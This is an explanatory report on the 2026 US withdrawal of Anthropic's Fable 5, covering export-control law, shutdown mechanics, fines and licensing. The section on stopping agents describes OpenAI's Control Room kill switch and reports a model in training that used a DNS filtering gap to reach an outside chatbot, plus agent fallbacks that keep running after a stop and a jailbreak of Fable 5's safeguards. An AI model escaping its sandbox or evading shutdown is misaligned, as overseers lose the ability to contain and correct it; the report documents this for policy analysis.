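| Anonymous consumer | An email address and an IP address | Unknown | Unknown, unless plainly abroad | Depends on the IP address |

The foreign employee is the easiest of the five to identify, because an employer knows whom it has hired. Anthropic could have removed those colleagues from its internal systems by name, though this would have somewhat hindered its own work on the models. The main obstacle is the consumer. Blocking foreign IP addresses, the quickest partial measure, would have complied with the letter for the first three users but left the models open to every foreign student, tourist and visa worker in the United States.

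The problem was much smaller for Mythos 5, which had only a short list of corporate customers. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June also covered their foreign employees, so nobody had to separate staff by nationality. Anthropic mentioned no nationality check when it announced Fable 5's return.

### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

When a model is withdrawn, a person using a chat window loses an answer, but an AI agent may be halfway through a job. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, carrying out each step the model proposes, reporting the result and requesting the next step. The program often runs on the customer's computer. If the provider refuses the next call, the agent receives no further steps, but the ones it has completed are not undone. An agent that was moving customer records from one database to another might leave half of them in each.

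Some agents keep working after their model is switched off, because their developers have set up a fallback that sends the next step to another model, possibly from another provider. The substitute has to continue the job from a record of what the first model did, and it may misinterpret the plan. A fallback is a bigger problem for a government trying to halt a dangerous agent, since switching off one model may leave the agent running on another.

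OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how a developer stops jobs that run its models, though it concerns research inside the company. On 9 November 2026 it presented Control Room, a central service that covers all the jobs in which its researchers run models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the steps. A job first registers with Control Room and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches the ID to every request it sends to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on its chips. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID, and the engine rejects the job's next request. The job's own code keeps running and can keep sending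 requests, but it gets no more output.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, a store of recent permissions that lets the engines handle many requests, and OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the company put the check in the engines because researchers' own code is scattered and changes often, whereas all requests pass through a few standard engines. The same reasoning favours stopping a public model at the provider's gateway over relying on thousands of customers to change their programs. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request until it returns. Engineers call this "failing closed", and it prevents an attacker from getting around a stop by disabling Control Room.

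OpenAI's new switch takes 35 seconds to stop a run once somebody gives the order. On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. That is more than 250 times as long as the new switch takes, and most of it was spent deciding. The hours between Lutnick's letter and the shutdown of Fable 5 were probably spent similarly, on reading the order and working out what it required.

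Control Room covers research, not the models the public uses. OpenAI says it has other tools for taking public models out of service, but it has not said how long they take. Blocking further output also does not undo anything an agent has already sent, bought or deleted.

### What a shutdown can't reach

The clearest limit on a withdrawal order is that it cannot recall published weights. Within a day of the June order, two Chinese companies offered alternatives to the withdrawn model. Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code, according to aicentral (2026) in *Investor and Informant*. Both are open-weight models, so Washington could not withdraw them. Zhipu told international customers that the ban proved they could not rely on American models, and its shares closed up 33% the following Monday. A Kimi K2.7 model was among those that later reproduced the exploit from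 Amazon's report in Anthropic's tests.

Governments can still stop some copies of the largest open models, because few people can run them at home. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each they fill 744 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2.7-Code has about a trillion parameters. Most people will use a copy of such a model on a rented server, and a government can order a host on its own territory to stop running it. Companies and states with their own data centres don't need a host. Smaller open models run on a single good computer, where nobody else can see them. Users also compress, retrain and rename open models, which makes copies hard to recognise even when investigators find one.

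Stolen weights would be even harder to deal with. A thief with enough computing power could run the model without the provider's classifiers, and an order to shut down the provider's service would not affect the stolen copy. The provider might not know that the copy existed.

A shutdown also doesn't recall the answers a model has already given. Fable 5's customers kept the code and text it wrote for them during its three days on sale. R Street adds that even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped an American from asking a question and passing the answer to a foreigner. Developers can also train other models on saved answers, which is called distillation, and whether that counts as an export is a legal question. aicentral says that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all relied heavily on Claude's answers to train earlier models, though outsiders can't easily measure this. If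 it is right, some of Claude's abilities already survive in systems that Anthropic can't switch off.

The US government's power to have a model switched off depends more on who owns the model and the servers than on where the servers are. Amazon removed Fable 5 from all its data centres, including those outside the United States, because Anthropic asked it to and both are American companies. A foreign developer that runs its model on foreign servers can ignore a letter from the Commerce Department unless it needs something from the United States badly enough to comply.

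### Blocks from outside the provider

A state that can't compel a provider can turn to the companies that connect the provider to its users. App stores are the most visible of these, and governments already use them this way. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025, when a federal law against the app came into force, and restored it the following month. People who had already installed TikTok could still open it. People who had installed a chatbot's app could likewise keep using it after its removal, and users could also reach the chatbot through a web browser.

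Internet providers can refuse to connect their customers to a service's address. China has blocked foreign websites this way for years. The block affects everyone in the country, including people who use the service for harmless work, and users can get around it with a VPN. It also leaves the model running in other countries, so it protects people from the service but not from what someone abroad does with it.

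Cloud companies can do more, because the model may be on their machines. In June, Amazon removed a model from all its cloud customers in one evening, at Anthropic's request. A government could order a cloud company to stop hosting a model whose developer refused to cooperate, but this would work only until the developer found another host.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to tighten US control over who may rent advanced chips. It is aimed at Chinese and other companies that use American chips in third countries through the cloud. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre serving such a company on a large scale. The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.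 The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, and some businesses have 90 days to comply. It gives officials a say over future shipments but no way to switch off chips already in a data centre.

A switch built into the chip is still only a proposal. In September 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for real-time kill switches in AI computing clusters, arguing that today's safety software is built on the assumption that the hardware will obey it, as reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Researchers have also suggested a small extra processor that holds a digital licence, which a regulator would have to renew periodically. The chip would stop working if the licence lapsed, and could also disable itself if someone tampered with it. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* notes that the researchers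 did not consider all their ideas feasible or free of drawbacks.

A chip runs whatever its owner loads onto it, so unless the switch could recognise a particular model, turning off the chip would stop every other job on it as well. An attacker who learned to operate the switch could shut down data centres. Chips already in use have no such licence, and makers outside the regulator's reach would have no reason to add one. Chip-level control could therefore at best apply to new hardware and take years to have much effect, whereas a provider can close its gateway the same day.

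## Did US law allow the order?

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before any "export" of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He had the power to require that only if letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export, and no court has decided whether it is. Most lawyers who have examined the question find that the Commerce Department had a good claim to control the models' weights and a much weaker one to control who may query them.

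### A licence requirement by private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US law on exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It covers commodities, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list sensitive items, give each a classification number and set out which destinations, buyers and uses need a licence. Companies can ship most unlisted items to most countries without one.

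An "is informed" letter changes that for a single company and takes effect immediately. As Rozenshtein notes, BIS avoids the delay of publishing a draft rule and taking comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that public restrictions often follow.

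Nvidia has received two well-known letters of this kind. In August 2022 BIS told it to get a licence before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, and that October BIS published a general rule on advanced chips. In April 2025 a second letter required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the earlier rules. Nvidia announced a charge of about $5.5 billion, and the government relented that summer. The letters were abrupt and costly, but it was clear what the export was, because Nvidia was shipping chips to China.

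### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one section of the statute. The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It matches the fear Lutnick gave as his reason but is a poor fit for his order, which covered every foreigner in the world. Under the order, a nurse in Portugal who wanted Fable 5 to tidy a spreadsheet needed an American licence. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd, and Mayer Brown says that using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever the country or use, has no precedent.

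The government can reasonably answer that the regulation is about diversion, in which goods sold to an innocent buyer end up with a forbidden one. A hosted model is very easy to divert. A Chinese intelligence officer can connect through a VPN in Lisbon and appear to Anthropic as a customer in Portugal, so a licence rule limited to China and Russia would stop only users who didn't hide their location. But according to Mayer Brown's summary, the regulation allows BIS to require licences for "specific exports", and it is hard to call all exports to everyone specific. BIS would presumably reply that the order was specific because it named two models.

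In 2018, Congress told the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The relevant provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows the department to use interim controls, including by informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress did foresee letters of this kind. The difficulty is that the provision applies to technologies the government has already identified through a formal process.

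On 18 June, four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the Commerce Department had gone through the required interagency review and public notice before treating the two models as an emerging technology and, if it hadn't, what allowed it to skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He said letters don't go through the same review as licence applications. That may well be right, but the members had asked about the procedure for identifying an emerging technology, which is separate from licence review.

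### What was the export?

Under the EAR, an export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. A "deemed export" inside the country requires a release of technology or source code. Lutnick's letter covered both. Either can apply to Fable 5 only if something was sent or released, which could be the weights, the model's answers, or access to the model itself.

Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the clearest fit, because they are "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review agrees that if Anthropic let a foreign engineer in San Francisco copy them, that would probably be a release. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected almost no users. It would have applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

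BIS once had a standing control of this kind under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list under the number 4E091. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally deleted 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although many accounts treat the rule as having ended in May 2025. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but his department had decided not to enforce it, and he used other provisions.

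Even model weights do not fit easily within the EAR's definition of "technology", which covers information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as the drawings for a jet engine. Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick did not say what Fable 5 was necessary for. The definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996 and the word does not refer to AI.

#### The answers

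If Fable 5 writes working attack code for someone in Beijing, the code clearly crosses a border, from Anthropic's servers to China. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer is arguably controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the EAR already controls, such as software for cyberattacks. Of the possible theories, this one comes closest to what officials said they feared.

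This theory covers very few answers, however. The Portuguese spreadsheet is not information for building weapons. To defend a complete ban under this theory, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's classifiers were too unreliable to stop the few controlled answers, so every answer had to be blocked. The legal question would then depend on the factual dispute about Amazon's bypass. The theory would also apply to any other company whose model wrote the same code, and eight other models did so in Anthropic's tests.

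Harvard Law Review adds an objection based on the letter itself. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the two models by name, without mentioning their outputs or listing any controlled items that the outputs might help to make. The answers he might have wanted to stop also did not exist yet when he wrote the letter.

#### Access

That leaves ordinary use, in which a foreigner types a question and gets a harmless reply. Here the government's position conflicts with its own earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS telling companies that "[t]he service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. According to Mayer Brown, BIS issued three advisory opinions on the cloud, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which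 companies have relied on widely and which were all still on the BIS website after the June order.

One can argue that those opinions addressed a different situation, because a customer who rents a server brings his own program and skill, whereas a customer of Fable 5 rents the skill. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If export controls are supposed to guard capability, it makes little sense to ignore this difference, but the regulations as written are about possession.

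For foreigners inside the United States, the legal question depends on the meaning of "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS said that letting a foreign person see an item is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and that theoretical or potential access to technology doesn't count either. A visitor who watches a machine stamp out parts has not necessarily learned how to build the machine. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees even less of how it works, because its weights, architecture and source code never appear on the screen. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call a reply from the model a release of the model.

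The government would probably respond that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's replies, a technique called distillation. On this argument, each account gives away a little of the technology, and all the accounts together amount to handing it over. Anthropic would have difficulty dismissing this, because it has repeatedly complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude.

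Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model to recovering source code from object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source with time and effort, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and not object code. If BIS doesn't treat the possibility of extracting source code as a release, it is difficult to see why it should treat the possibility of distilling a model as one.

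The comparison works only for foreigners in the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export, like sending any other software. Another point in Anthropic's favour applies everywhere. Distillation produces a different model with different weights, which can copy much of what Claude does without revealing how Claude does it. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, which a provider can look for. A ban on bulk querying would have addressed the worry about distillation without affecting anyone who asked ten questions a day.

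#### Had Anthropic already published it?

The EAR exempts published software, and Harvard Law Review mentions this as a plausible defense for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was on sale to everyone. The defense makes more sense as a reply to the government than alongside Anthropic's other argument, that users never receive the model, because Anthropic can hardly have published the model to people who never receive it. If Commerce insists that access to Fable 5 amounts to receiving its technology, then Anthropic gave that technology to the whole public on 9 June, three days before the letter. The government could respond that publishing means making something available without restrictions on passing it on, and that a service with accounts and terms of use doesn't qualify. The exemption could not cover Mythos 5, because only selected partners ever had it.

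### The case for the government

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) starts a defence of the order from the premise that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to control. An American company may not email a foreign intelligence service the controlled instructions for a cyberweapon, so it would be strange if it could lawfully offer that service a model that writes such instructions on request. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis in the public record for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

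Urgency also supports the government's case. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Congress seems to have accepted this reason for acting quickly on incomplete evidence when it provided for interim controls in 2018.

These are good arguments for some kind of order. They would largely justify a licence requirement for the weights, for Mythos 5, or for a defined class of cybersecurity answers, but they give much weaker support to an order covering every use by every foreigner. Mayer Brown warns that the same reading could apply to any American cloud product that foreigners use, particularly security tools that find software flaws. It suggests a more orderly route, in which BIS would publish a control under 0Y521, its holding category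 for items it has not yet classified, so that all developers would know which technical features bring a model under the rules.

Other laws would not have served Lutnick much better. The president can restrict many dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Treasury already uses that law to stop Americans supplying certain cloud services to Russia. But the law's Berman Amendment protects the exchange of "informational materials", an exception the export rules lack. According to the Harvard Law Review, a model's answers arguably fall within it. An executive order on foreign threats to American information technology was another candidate, but it was written to deal with imports.

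### Why no judge ruled on it

People who sue a federal agency for exceeding its powers usually do so under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. But section 4821 of the same title of the US Code exempts government actions under ECRA from the Act's rules on public comment and judicial review.

Two kinds of claim survive. One is that the agency acted entirely outside its authority, which is very hard to prove. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a case from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court held that the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act and could otherwise win only by showing that the department had broken a clear and specific command in the statute. Showing that the department's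 reading was doubtful was not enough. A challenger to the June order would have had to meet the same test. It could have pointed out that ECRA defines a deemed export as a release or transfer of "technology or source code", but the government would have replied that the wording is open to interpretation and that this is enough to defeat the claim.

Constitutional claims also survive, and the most promising might have been about procedure. In 2014 the same court ruled for the Ralls Corporation, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. Anthropic received a phone call, a 90-minute deadline and a letter without evidence. However, it is far from certain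 whether the right to keep selling a service to foreigners counts as property in this sense.

The order might also be open to a free speech challenge. The 1990s fights over encryption did not settle in court whether the government can control intangible code, though Hoefer treats them as having established that it can. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges in California held that the export rules on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The full court cancelled that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court ruled again. A challenge over Fable 5 would argue that Americans have a right to receive what the model writes. The government would reply that its order left Americans free to use the model and that Anthropic chose to cut them off.

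Only one company is known to have challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. That made it a better plaintiff than most American customers, because the order itself, and not just Anthropic's way of obeying it, shut those developers out. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would ask for a temporary block in the meantime.

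Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, the emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, the kind of interest a due-process claim needs, and it invoked the protection for informational materials.

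Anthropic's customers had Fable 5 back eight days after Legion filed its suit, and Legion dropped the case before any court ruled on the merits. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". There is no sign of a later suit against the order. The rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concern the supply-chain label, which rests on different laws.

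The same could easily happen again. "Is informed" letters are private, so customers may not know what to challenge. The company that receives one has the strongest case, but it needs the department's goodwill to get a licence. That is probably part of why Anthropic negotiated and never sued over the letter. The department can also end a lawsuit by lifting the restriction.

### The Remote Access Security Act

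On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explained that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. The bill's sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). He was mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips.

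The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Almost any foreign user's access to a model on a server in Virginia could meet that definition, even if the user is in Boston. The bill has no list of countries. It would add remote access alongside exports throughout ECRA, including in the paragraph that lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence, and it would make the company that provides the access liable to penalties.

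Had the bill been law in June, it would have settled most of the argument about whether access is an export, and Lutnick could have sent much the same letter with a much stronger legal basis. He would still have had to determine that there was a serious risk, but the bill doesn't say what evidence that requires. The bill requires the department to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but this duty might not apply to an order like June's, because a private letter to one company isn't a regulation.

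Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that existing law did not allow it. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS needs new authority to control remote access, authority Lutnick assumed he already had. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, since legislators sometimes vote to clarify what they think the law already says. BIS's own support for the bill is stronger evidence. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pushed for it, apparently because it thought the statute needed to change.

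In November BIS regulated remote access to chips without waiting for a new statute, through a rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it. Even so, BIS has a stronger legal basis for the rule than Lutnick had for the order in June, because the chips left the United States and BIS treats a later change in how their owner uses them as a new transfer. Lutnick had no comparable basis where Fable 5's weights never left an American server.

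The bill has not advanced since January. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), and both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee. At the end of June, Lawler tried to attach his text to a larger House bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. Legislators are now trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. That proposal would not decide whether using a hosted model is an export. If the Senate doesn't pass Lawler's bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses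 and would have to be reintroduced.

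## What do fines, licences and training bans do, and what do they leave running?

Lutnick's order had a doubtful legal basis, but it took Fable 5 offline in one evening. Fines, licences and limits on training usually rest on clearer law, and a company can often argue its case beforehand or appeal afterwards, but they work more slowly. Most affect the provider's money or its next model, so customers can keep using the current one.

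### The size of a fine

The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission must set the actual sum according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must keep it proportionate.

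A jailbreak is not itself a breach of the Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that a provider had breached one of these duties, intentionally or negligently. In the case of Fable 5, Anthropic could have argued that outside testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch. The Commission could not have fined Anthropic in June, because its power to fine began only on 2 August 2026. By early December it had not fined anyone under Article 101.

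A rough calculation shows how such a fine might affect a provider's choices. Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it, €5 billion a year, from the model with the jailbreak. That is about €13.7 million a day, so the maximum fine equals roughly 44 days of revenue from the model. Taking the model down for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was away, would cost about €260 million. A provider concerned purely with money would withdraw the model voluntarily only if it put the chance of paying the maximum fine above 43%. In practice the threshold is lower, since many customers would keep paying for an older model and the provider has a reputation to protect. But past fines give companies reason to put the chance of paying well below that.

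### What became of real fines

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and without properly informing people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for lacking age checks and for not reporting a March 2023 data breach that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It ordered the company to run a six-month publicity campaign across Italian media. These penalties did not restrict ChatGPT, and Italians kept using it.

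PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that a court in Rome agreed in March 2025 to suspend the fine if OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full amount, which the company did that May. On 18 March 2026, almost exactly three years after the data breach, the court annulled the Garante's decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, without deciding whether the company had broken the law. By then OpenAI had paid nothing. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one member state answers mostly to that state's regulator for its business across the EU. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante finished its case, so the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland.

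Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public. Days earlier, a Luxembourg court had annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

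The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against Ireland's regulator, says the regulator has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has issued. The regulator oversees most of the large American technology companies. Much of the unpaid money is tied up in appeals, so companies may still pay some of it. But a provider deciding what to do about a faulty model this week has little reason to fear a fine it might have to pay years later.

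Clearview AI, an American company, sells police forces a tool that matches a face against billions of photographs copied from the internet. Greece, Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added a further penalty in 2023. In 2024 the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid nothing and apparently had not deleted Europeans' data.

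Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European privacy fine. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the notice of the Greek fine, nobody came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had imposed the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and did not expect payment. The Dutch regulator didn't expect payment either, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), although Clearview had lost the right to appeal its fine by never objecting to it.

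Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, which it held to be beyond the reach of British law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that British privacy law did apply and sent the case back.

Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, justified not deleting French residents' data by saying that nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is French. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it could not tell which of its users were foreign, and it blocked all of them. The US government could prosecute Anthropic and its staff. Clearview carried on as before, and the French regulator had no Clearview assets to seize.

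The Dutch regulator partly got around this by targeting Clearview's customers. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, warned that Dutch organisations using the tool could "expect hefty fines" (Euronews, 2024). Such a threat can cut a foreign provider off from customers in one country, but only those who can't hide their use and have something to lose. Experts told Solomon that European regulators have had more success with companies established in the EU, such as Google, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI now has a base there too, so a final fine against it would be far easier to collect than one against Clearview.

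### Approval before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any general chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials call this "filing", but in practice providers wait for the CAC's acceptance before launching, so it works much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services.

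A technical document published by a Chinese standards committee in February 2024 describes what the assessment measures. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political, and tests the model on at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These tests measure how a model responds to ordinary or obviously forbidden questions. A model could pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and someone trying to jailbreak it needs to find only one method that works.

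The Chinese system has more force after release. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if the breach is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. In June 2025 the CAC announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and the small programs that run inside Chinese messaging services, in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Filing makes enforcement easier because the regulator already knows who runs each registered service. It doesn't help with weights that a Chinese company has published and users abroad have downloaded. The Measures also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

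The American scheme is voluntary. In the executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The framework includes a classified process for benchmarking models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), and developers would work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked parts of it. David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him to object, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

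Agencies had 60 days to do this work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), so the framework was not finished when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Under a finished framework, officials could have examined the model and asked for changes, but they could not have refused a release or ended a service that had already started.

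In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies that stay outside the order's pathway now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, S&P Global reported. That makes the review scheme less voluntary than it looks on paper. A developer can skip the review, but it then risks a letter like the one Anthropic received after release, when a shutdown does the most harm because customers have already built on the model.

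Kessler also told the committee that the June letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. If so, officials either completed that evaluation in the three days after release or already had serious concerns beforehand. In a post quoted by Japan Today, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that a functioning administration would have asked Anthropic for more testing or safeguards before the launch. That criticism is fair if officials already had concerns by then, but weaker if they learned of the problem only from Amazon, because government testers had examined the safeguards before launch and had not found a universal jailbreak.

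With thirty more days, reviewers might have found the bypass, particularly if officials had asked Amazon to test the model. But no review can match the number and variety of people who probe a model once it is on sale, so some flaws will appear after approval. What a licence can do then depends on whether the issuing authority can suspend it. China's regulators can, but the American order does not include that power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license the outside organisations that assess AI companies, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains, and would let the commerce secretary restrict development in an emergency.

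### Orders about training data

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' public Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The order covered the use of data for training, so Meta could have kept its existing AI features running, but it switched off several of them in Brazil while it negotiated. On 30 August the ANPD let training go ahead after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and exclude the data of under-18s.

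Ireland's regulator got a similar pause without a formal order. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta began only in May 2025, with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters on what the model could reveal. In August 2024 the regulator applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. The Cross-Border Data Forum contrasts these results with the failed Italian fine, and argues that regulators have changed AI products more through quick pressure than through penalties.

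None of these measures stopped finished models from running, because training and use are separate operations. Training changes a model's weights, while answering a question only reads them. A provider that has to stop training can keep serving the weights from its last run for as long as it likes. The restriction harms the provider over time, because the model falls behind newer ones and lacks information about recent events, but customers may not notice for months.

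A training restriction can make a faulty model harder to repair. Developers often correct bad behaviour by fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the model's training on chosen examples. If a rule forbids all further training, the provider can keep running the faulty model but can't fine-tune it.

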